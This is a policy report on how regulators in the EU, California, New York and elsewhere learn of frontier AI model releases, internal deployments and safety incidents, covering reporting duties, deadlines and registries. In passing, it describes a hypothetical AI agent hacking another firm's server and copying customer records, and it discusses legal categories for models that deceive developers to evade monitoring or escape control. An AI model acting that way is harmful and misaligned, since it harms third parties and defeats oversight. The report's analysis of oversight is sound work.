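# How Regulators Learn of AI Model Releases and Safety Incidents in Time

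## What regulators need to learn and where delay arises

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws regulating these companies since 2024, and several governments have set up institutes to study their models. These governments and institutes can respond to a new model or an accident only after they learn of it, and the developer initially holds most of the facts.

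### Why developers know more, and what early knowledge allows

A developer chooses the training data, runs the safety tests and keeps the logs of what its models do. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a government would want from developers: plans for coming training runs, safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and records of harm and near misses. Some of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, so the case for more reporting does not come only from the industry's critics. Kolt and colleagues argue that lawmakers fall behind the technology without such reports. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act, for example, did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which chatbots run.

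Developers, too, see only part of some incidents. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describe cases in which a developer can see a model give dangerous help but not what the user then does with it. A hospital, a bank or the police may have that information instead.

Authorities benefit from learning early because most of what they can do becomes harder with time. They can warn the people affected, a use of incident reports that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) includes in its case for a reporting system. They can also have the model tested. Kolt and colleagues give the example of national security specialists who learn of a new cyber or biological capability and propose further evaluations, which can change the terms of a release only if they come before it. Authorities can also ask the developer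 to preserve evidence. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that investigators need records of a system's actions and permissions and of the company's own approvals to reconstruct a failure. A company may overwrite such records in the ordinary course of business.

Finally, an authority may be able to order a correction. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the AI Act expressly requires authorities to act, for instance by ordering a recall, only when a serious incident involves a "high-risk" AI system, meaning one in a sensitive use such as hiring. For the most capable general-purpose models, the European Commission may decide whether to step in.

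Four authorities come up repeatedly in this field. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives incident reports under SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law. The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, evaluates advanced models for the British government. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, does similar work within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The British and American bodies test and advise more than they enforce, so they may have to pass what they learn to another office before anyone can issue an order.

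### Releases and internal use

A release makes a model available outside the company. In a general release, anyone can use the model, usually through an app or a paid programming interface. In a limited release, only selected customers can use it. A preview is an early version that the developer offers for trial, to few or many users, before committing to a finished product. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it.

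How a model is released affects what a regulator can see and what it can still change. A general release is public immediately. A limited release may reach only a handful of firms under confidentiality agreements, and a regulator outside that group may not hear of it. Bommasani and colleagues note that open weights let outsiders inspect a model closely but may also be easier to misuse, and that the developer often can't easily track what happens to them. A company can alter or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not copies that other people have downloaded.

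Internal use is a developer's own use of a model, including testing, before or without any release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses "internal deployment" more narrowly, for models that already do real work inside the company, such as writing its code or running its experiments. These models often have fewer safeguards and wider access than the versions customers get. They are also less visible from outside. A released model draws user complaints, press coverage and tests by independent researchers and competitors, whereas outsiders learn of an internal one when the company chooses to disclose it. The paper contrasts this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data.

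This blind period can be long. Developers already use models internally, sometimes well before the public sees them, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), and they may have commercial reasons never to release some of their best ones. A notice that the law requires at release would then come late or not at all. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends regular reports on internal use because reports attached to each release can leave out continuing work, such as AI research, that isn't part of any one product.

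### Incidents and near misses

In everyday speech, an incident is something that went wrong, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Definitions differ on whether "incident" includes near misses, so people using different definitions count and report different events.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm, and the OECD expressly includes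 near misses in this category.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive built from press reports and other open sources, defines incidents more broadly. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. An event is a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this test, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. The guide also normally excludes errors that stay within testing and have no consequences.

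An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code, might try to break into another company's server during a test. If it gets in and copies customer records, both definitions can count an incident. If an administrator at the other company spots it and cuts the connection just in time, the database can still record an incident, while the OECD would class the event as a hazard. If the developer's own filter blocks the attempt, it may still be a hazard under the OECD's definition, but the database will usually have no entry. A regulator might well want to know about the blocked attempt, since the next filter may fail.

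Harm can also be hard to establish after the fact. In one early classification of 100 records in the AI Incident Database, coders marked 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. Those records rest on public sources, and a developer with full logs would have fewer unclear cases. But when a duty to report depends on proven harm, someone must first establish that harm occurred, which takes time. According to Gomez and colleagues, most of the reporting triggers in the AI Act and SB 53 depend on proven harm.

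### From event to awareness

Four waits separate an event from the moment a regulator is in a position to respond.

**Event to detection.** The first delay can arise before the developer notices an incident. Companies run automatic filters while a model is working, slower checks on whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs, so the same event may be detected within seconds or only at the next review. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, and the share could be quite different for misbehaving agents. However, *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes recent cases in which developers' monitoring covered only part of the activity and a first search missed an incident.

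**Detection to decision.** Someone at the company must then judge whether the law requires reporting the event. Gomez and colleagues tested a set of eight escalation criteria on ten incidents, some real and some constructed. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause. Harm that builds up in small pieces was harder to catch, and the framework caught it only because one criterion groups incidents with a common root cause and assesses them together. For example, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. One such image might rate as a moderate harm, but together they were severe, and a reviewer who assesses each case separately may never reach the threshold. The researchers tested their own framework, and only on paper, so the exercise shows where a decision can stall but not how long the delay lasts.

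The developer often has discretion here too. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary rulebook that helps companies comply with the AI Act, lets the developer assess whether a near miss is serious enough to undermine its safety case. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) concludes that a near miss may reach the AI Office soonest through an update to the company's safety documents rather than an incident report. The paper uses the term "detection asymmetry" to describe how the same company sees the problem and decides whether to report it.

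**Decision to report.** Engineers and lawyers draft the text, managers approve it, and the company sends it.

Delay can arise after a regulator receives a report, because someone able to understand it still has to read it. Kolt and colleagues want the recipient to have technical competence, secure handling of sensitive material, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. These may be spread across different offices, and a biosecurity agency may be better placed to judge one report and a cybersecurity agency another. Bommasani and colleagues add that regulators need permanent staff to read and investigate reports. They put the estimated cost of handling mandatory cyber-incident reports at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in the billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger.

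A hypothetical case shows how the delays add up. On 2 March, an AI agent that a developer is testing internally breaks into another firm's server and copies customer records. The live filters miss it, but a review of old logs uncovers it on 23 March. The company's lawyers and engineers agree on 2 April that they must report it, and the company sends the report on 7 April, the last day allowed under a hypothetical law that requires reports within 15 days of detection. A clerk registers the report that day. The first specialist who can understand it and act on it reads it on 13 April, 42 days after the break-in.

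Now suppose that the legislature cuts the limit from 15 days to three and the company complies.

| Wait | Days under a 15-day limit | Days under a 3-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | 21 | 21 |
| Detection to decision | 10 | 2 |
| Decision to report | 5 | 1 |
| Receipt to informed reading | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 42 | 30 |

The limit has fallen by 80 per cent and the total delay by 29 per cent. In general, a limit of *L* days that runs from detection puts a ceiling on two of the waits together:

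total delay ≤ (event to detection) + *L* + (receipt to informed reading)

Even if *L* were zero, 27 days would remain in this example. Better monitoring would shorten the 21 days before detection, and more or better-trained staff at the authority would shorten the six days at the end. Statutes differ on when the time limit starts to run. If it started only once the company had decided that the event was reportable, it would not shorten the ten days of deliberation either.

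The waits also affect one another. A company with three days to decide may report anything doubtful, which lengthens the specialist's queue. Bommasani and colleagues warn that overly broad criteria have buried useful reports among irrelevant ones in other fields, and they advise starting with a narrow set of reportable harms. If the set is very narrow, however, developers have no duty to pass on early signs of trouble.

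To measure these delays, an authority needs a separate date for each stage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's reporting template includes an incident's start, end and detection dates but does not formally define them. The start and detection dates show how long the incident went undetected. To measure the later delays, the authority would also need to know when the company made its decision and when the authority's own specialist opened the file. Some harms have no start date. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. For steady conditions like this, they propose monitoring the rate and raising an alert when it changes abnormally.

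### Three routes to a regulator

Word can reach an authority because the developer tells it, because the authority looks, or because someone else tells it.

Developers notify regulators of new models and report incidents to them. These disclosures can provide more detail than any other source because developers have the logs, but they are subject to all four waits.

An authority can look for information itself by searching public sources, repeatedly checking a company's pages for changes, or demanding documents. It then doesn't have to wait for the developer to decide whether to report, but there must be something to find. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily automated search of world news that picks up events from one to four days earlier. That search would miss a break-in that no newspaper has reported. Formal demands can also obtain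 a company's internal files, but an official must know enough to ask for them. Kwon and Casper describe this as a circle, in which oversight requires information that only oversight could compel.

The third route is through employees, outside testers, customers, victims, journalists and other public bodies. *Regulating AI Agents* describes several channels that EU law provides for this: alerts from a scientific panel that advises on the AI Act, protected reports by whistleblowers, complaints from citizens, and complaints from companies that build products on someone else's model. Such informants may know of a failure before the developer does. In the invented case, suppose that the firm whose server the agent entered notices the intrusion on 9 March and calls the authority that day. If a specialist again takes six days to get to the message, the authority would understand the problem on 15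 March, eight days before the developer's own log review. But the firm knows only that it has had an intruder. Unless the traces point to an AI agent, it will probably report an ordinary break-in to the police or a cybersecurity agency, and the AI authority will hear of it only if one of them recognises that an AI agent was involved.

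## Duties to notify regulators of new models

Frontier AI laws use two methods to inform regulators of new models: the developer notifies the regulator directly, or it publishes a document that the regulator's staff have to find. The EU requires developers to notify the European Commission, sometimes before they have finished training the model. California's main requirement at release is a report on the developer's own website, so a developer can comply fully without state officials noticing the release.

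| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | How the authority learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 52 notification | The model meets the systemic-risk condition, or the developer learns that it will | Without delay, two weeks at most | The developer notifies the Commission |
| EU: Model Report under the Code of Practice | Placing the model on the EU market | Before that date | The developer sends it to the AI Office |
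| California: transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at deployment | Officials must find it on the developer's website |
| California: internal-use summary | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | The developer sends it to Cal OES |
| New York: registration | Being a covered developer | Not tied to a release | The developer registers with the state |
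| China: algorithm filing | Publishing a covered service | Within 10 days of publication | The developer files with a national registry |

### Notice to the European Commission

The earliest of these duties arises under Article 52 of the AI Act. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the Act's condition for systemic risk, or after the developer learns that it will. The condition is that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps).

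Developers can estimate this figure in advance. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters (its weights) and 15 trillion training tokens (the short pieces of text it learns from) would need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, well above the EU threshold. A company has to settle the parameter and token counts and reserve the computers before training starts. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the passage in which EU lawmakers pointed to this planning to explain the two-week limit.

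The Commission could therefore learn of a model months before its release, but the notice may contain little information. The developer must supply the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which could be little more than a compute figure. Article 52 does not require a planned release date or any safety test results. The developer may also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can reject that argument.

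If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model once it learns of it. It can also designate models on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. These powers depend on someone else alerting the Commission or on its staff finding the model. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but Article 52 sets no specific deadline for adding a model to the list.

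The safety information comes later, in a Safety and Security Model Report. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to giving the AI Office this report before they place a covered model on the EU market. OpenAI, one of the signatories, describes its version of this commitment in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with frontier AI laws. OpenAI documents its risk assessments and safety measures in the report. It promises to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for instance after further training or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether to update the report, and it can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

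### Publication and confidential summaries in California

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), every frontier developer's report must give the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the company.

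A "large" frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part in them. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

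A developer can include all this information in a system card, the technical document that companies already publish with many models. The developer may black out trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the unredacted text for five years. It doesn't have to send the report to the state.

Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify in writing. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers disclose these assessments publicly. The committee lists the switch to confidential summaries among the changes that legislators made to address opposition.

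According to the copy of the statute on the legal database Counsel Stack, Cal OES must limit access to these internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the state's public records law does not apply to them. The statute expressly allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to forward incident reports and certain employee reports to other state agencies and the federal government, but it has no similar provision for the summaries. An official who reads something alarming about a model's biological capabilities may therefore lack a clear way to share it with a biosecurity agency.

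Cal OES also has little power to respond by itself. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that the office lacks clear authority to make companies change their behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless a company has broken the law.

Because summaries are due every three months, Cal OES may not hear about a model for three months if the company starts using it the day after sending a summary. The wait would average about six and a half weeks if models entered internal use at random points in the cycle and companies finished their assessments by the next due date. Companies must summarise their assessments but do not have to announce models, so Cal OES could learn of a risk without learning when the model that poses it came into use.

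### Which developers the laws cover

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would have to notify the European Commission but would not have to publish a transparency report in California. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that first passed that mark in February 2027 would therefore not count as large until January 2028.

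The Institute for Law & AI found that, as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI qualified as large. If so, xAI had to publish basic facts about a new frontier model, such as its languages and intended uses, but did not have to publish risk assessments or send internal-use summaries to Cal OES.

That count is probably out of date. OpenAI has settled its own status by presenting the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that SB 53 requires. xAI has become SpaceXAI, and if SpaceX counts as an affiliate, their combined revenue would almost certainly make it a large developer. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused SpaceXAI of possibly breaking California law by not publishing transparency reports. Anthropic and Meta have also released more capable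 models since January, and some may have crossed the threshold.

It is hard to be more precise because SB 53 did not create a public list of covered companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* relied on outside estimates of training compute to place Mistral, a French developer, and Cohere, a Canadian one, below California's compute threshold. State officials face the same difficulty when a developer publishes no report, because they first have to find out whether it owed one.

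### New York, China and the former federal rule

New York's RAISE Act addresses part of this problem by requiring developers to register with the state. Officials then know which companies they supervise and whom to call, but they would still need another source to learn that a registered company has a new model.

China requires a filing for each service. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024) describes a national registry that the government announced in 2021 and expanded in 2022 and 2023. It covers algorithms that generate new content and those that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider must submit its name, the algorithm's field of application and a self-assessment directly to the authorities within 10 days of publication, so the deadline can fall after the public already has the service. According to the paper, the registry exists mainly to manage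 the effects of generative AI on public opinion and prevent social disruption, so its records may be less useful for judging whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

The United States once had a federal reporting rule under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, which required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models that also had dangerous "dual-use" capabilities, developers would have had to report current and planned training, the security of the training process, who owned the weights and how they were protected, and safety test results. McKernon and colleagues noted in September 2024 that no existing model had reached the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule had much chance to operate. None of the current state duties described here requires notice of planned training.

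### Previews, modified models and internal use

Whether a preview counts as a release depends on the legal definition. Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, so a preview for ten companies can trigger the transparency report, as a public launch does. But the statute excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and a company could try to describe an early trial that way.

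The EU AI Act, by contrast, regulates only models placed on the EU market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains, so a preview restricted to American customers could fall outside it. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026, only users selected by the US government could try it at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. If none of them were in the EU, OpenAI could have argued that the Model Report was not yet due, although people outside the company were already using the model.

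It can be unclear when a modified model counts as new. Developers often keep training a model after release or connect it to new tools, and either step can make it more capable. California requires another transparency report only for a "substantially modified" version, and each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. In the EU, Article 52 does not separately require notification of later versions of a model that the Commission already knows about. A signatory to the Code may need to update its Model Report, but the signatory itself first judges whether the change is material.

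Internal use is the largest gap in these duties. SB 53 does not require a transparency report until the developer makes the model available to a third party. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with Article 52, which may require notice while the model is still in training. A developer that intends to sell the model in Europe has good reason to notify early, but one that intends to keep it for its own research could argue that the Act does not yet apply.

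OpenAI's framework is similarly narrow. The company applies its assessment process to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", with respect to the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. OpenAI used its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, internally before releasing it publicly in September 2026. In August, the company announced that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. A state official who relied on the transparency report alone would have had no document about Astra before the release, although OpenAI's announcement had made the model's existence public.

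### The dispute over OpenAI's risk assessments

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. The framework names four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. OpenAI defined three tiers of severity for all of these except manipulation. It released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but did not publish a tier for any of them.

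OpenAI did publish evaluations of GPT-5.6 and Astra under its Preparedness Framework, a separate internal policy, and gave Astra that policy's highest cybersecurity rating. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, one of the dangers OpenAI itself had been warning about. OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices match the law.

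The *Frontier Governance Framework* supports each side in part. OpenAI wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a model's remaining risk, and that it records the results in its SB 53 transparency report. But it also wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it described most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. A court might accept that OpenAI did not have to publish a tier number. Omitting the loss-of-control section entirely is harder to defend, because SB 53 treats a model's evasion of its developer's control as a catastrophic risk and requires large developers to summarise their assessments of such risks.

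The two sides had already argued over the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in February, when the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards the framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that high cyber risk called for those safeguards only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Such ambiguity makes it harder to establish that a company has breached rules it wrote for itself.

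By mid-November 2026, California had announced no finding or penalty over the missing assessments. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) mentions broader monitoring of AI companies' compliance with state law, but the subpoena concerned cybersecurity incidents. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* both describe claims of public nuisance and unfair competition based on the conduct of OpenAI's agents during testing, and neither mentions a claim about missing release assessments.

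The episode also shows an advantage of publication. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's system cards with the company's framework because both were public, and nobody outside Cal OES can do the same with a confidential summary. But the Midas Project's analysis appeared about three months after the GPT-5.6 preview, too late for an official who waited for it to raise the issue before that release.

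### Voluntary testing before release

Some governments get earlier access to models through agreements. As of October 2026, the United States and Britain had arrangements to evaluate models before public release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute do most of the testing. Other countries have less access. Singapore, for example, signed an agreement with Anthropic that month on evaluation, testing standards and incident response, but did not get priority access to unreleased models.

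Early access lets government specialists probe the model itself for dangers that the developer's tests overlooked. OpenAI promised such access in August 2026, when it announced that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities. The developer still decides when to hand over the model and, in most cases, whether to release it afterwards. Hashim's main complaint in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, a commentary on an earlier OpenAI model, is that frontier companies make the final decision on what to release and when. Most other governments have no more power over these decisions. The *Mapping* study found that only the EU, among the twenty jurisdictions covered, imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, and that almost none of the evaluation bodies examined can act on what they find.

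The American arrangements became more formal in 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order with a 30-day review period. Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes policy analysts Dean Ball, who was fairly confident that the order was a mistake, and Dave Kasten, who considered the review period a "reasonable compromise". Kasten worried more about internal use, pointing out that Anthropic had been using its Mythos model internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. A review that begins when a company prepares to release a model would not cover that month.

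### The case for a model registry

A model registry would replace some of this patchwork with a single government database. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register each qualifying frontier model before public deployment. Each entry would include the developer's identity, the model's size and training compute, the type and origin of its training data, its security measures, its safety test results and the plans for monitoring it after release. Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. They could group similar models into families and keep full records only for the most capable ones.

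Their main argument is that governments routinely keep such records in other industries. American drug manufacturers list their plants and products with the Food and Drug Administration. Chemical companies must register any substance they make in or import into the EU in quantities above one tonne a year. With a similar database, officials could check which models a new rule would cover, match an incident report to a particular model, and know whom to contact in an emergency. In California, a registry would have companies notify the state directly instead of only publishing the information, and officials could see which companies have duties under SB 53.

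McKernon and colleagues respond to three objections to a model registry. First, the registry would hold trade secrets, and less careful groups could copy training methods if they leaked, so the paper recommends a confidential database run directly by government. Second, detailed or frequent reporting could slow developers down and overwhelm the officials who process it. McKernon and colleagues would therefore collect only information with a clear purpose and align the forms across countries. Third, developers might file late or inaccurately because an entry can invite further regulation. To prevent this, the paper recommends fines set as a percentage of turnover and a rule that business customers may use only registered models.

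Some opponents also suspect that registration would be the first step towards licensing, in which a company needs permission to release a model. McKernon and colleagues reject licensing for now because safety standards are still immature, and they deny that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But they also list licensing, audits and mandatory off-switches among the measures a registry could later support, so the suspicion is reasonable, even if the first version would only collect information.

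A registry would also share some weaknesses of existing laws. Neither a duty to register before public deployment nor a ban on unregistered models for business customers would cover a model that stays inside the company. Legislators could close this gap by requiring registration when training begins or when staff first use the model for real work. Both events happen inside the company, so officials would need a way to verify the dates, such as records from the data centres that supplied the computing power.

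## Duties to report incidents and when the clock starts

Even when a regulator knows about a model, it depends largely on the developer to report what goes wrong. As of mid-November 2026, two laws require frontier developers to make such reports: the EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The AI Act also has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, but regulators probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

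| | EU: general-purpose models (Article 55 and Code) | EU: high-risk systems (Article 73) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Disputable until December 2027 or August 2028 | In force | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Definition | Serious incident: one of four listed harms | Same | Critical safety incident: three kinds of harm, or deception of the developer | Same as California | Same as California |
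| Trigger | Awareness that the model was involved (Code) | Awareness of the incident | Discovery of the incident | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Same as New York |
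| Recipient | AI Office | National authority, or the AI Office for some companies | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Required content | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, response | Details of the incident; an incomplete first report is allowed | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Same as California | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description |
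| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Administrative fines | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Serious incidents in the EU

Both EU duties apply to a "serious incident". Sidhu and colleagues explain that this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not cover near misses.

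Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. It doesn't set a deadline in days. The duty has applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later.

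The Code of Practice adds deadlines for the companies that sign it. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. They have ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The deadline may be shorter for a cyberattack than for a death because an attack may still be spreading.

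The first report gives approximate dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and what the company has done in response. The company can analyse the root cause later, so the AI Office hears about the incident early and the company doesn't have to guess at its cause. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

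The Code is voluntary, and the fines are for breaches of Article 55. If a signatory reported a cyberattack on the eighth day, it would have broken its commitment, but to fine it, the Commission would probably still have to show that the delay was undue.

The Commission published a reporting template for general-purpose models in November 2025. The template doesn't define the detection date, so a company could enter the day a monitor raised an alert or the day its staff confirmed what had happened, which may be weeks apart. An official comparing two companies' reporting times could then wrongly conclude that one reported faster, when the two had only recorded detection differently.

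These deadlines do not cover near misses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* explains that the AI Office learns of near misses through updates to safety documents, and that a developer can leave a near miss unreported if it decides its safety case is still valid.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The company that provides the system must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. These are outer limits, because the provider must report immediately once it establishes that its system probably caused the incident. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

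A frontier developer often has no duty to report under Article 73, even when its model is at fault. If a recruitment company builds a hiring tool on someone else's model, the recruitment company is usually the provider, so it makes the report. Under the 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, a defined class of providers now reports directly to the AI Office, with the same deadlines.

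It is unclear whether Article 73 currently has any practical effect. The *Mapping* study counts it as binding and in force, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Both accounts could be right if Article 73 already applies but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not. A company could then argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

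### Critical safety incidents in the American states

SB 53 has a longer deadline than most of these laws and a narrower definition. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, a frontier developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
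- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a company's most capable model, SB 53 would not require a report until the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe, which could be months after the thieves started using the model.

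The catastrophe category is also hard to apply because the statute doesn't make clear how much harm must occur before an incident qualifies. A developer could argue that the risk has not materialised until the harm reaches the statute's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A regulator could reply that any harm from such a risk is enough, since the category mentions only "harm".

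SB 53's deception category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a developer can test whether a model will deceive without reporting each time it does. Outside such tests, the developer must decide whether the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and SB 53 gives no threshold for "materially".

The whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53 use a slightly wider definition, which counts theft of model weights if it causes property damage, even if nobody is hurt. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't widen the company's duty to report.

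A developer has 15 days to notify Cal OES of an incident. If the developer finds that the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. Cal OES might therefore hear about the most urgent incidents two weeks after another agency does, unless that agency passes the report on.

A report under SB 53 needs to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to, whereas the EU's Code calls for updates every four weeks. SB 53 also limits civil penalties to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under the statute if it doesn't.

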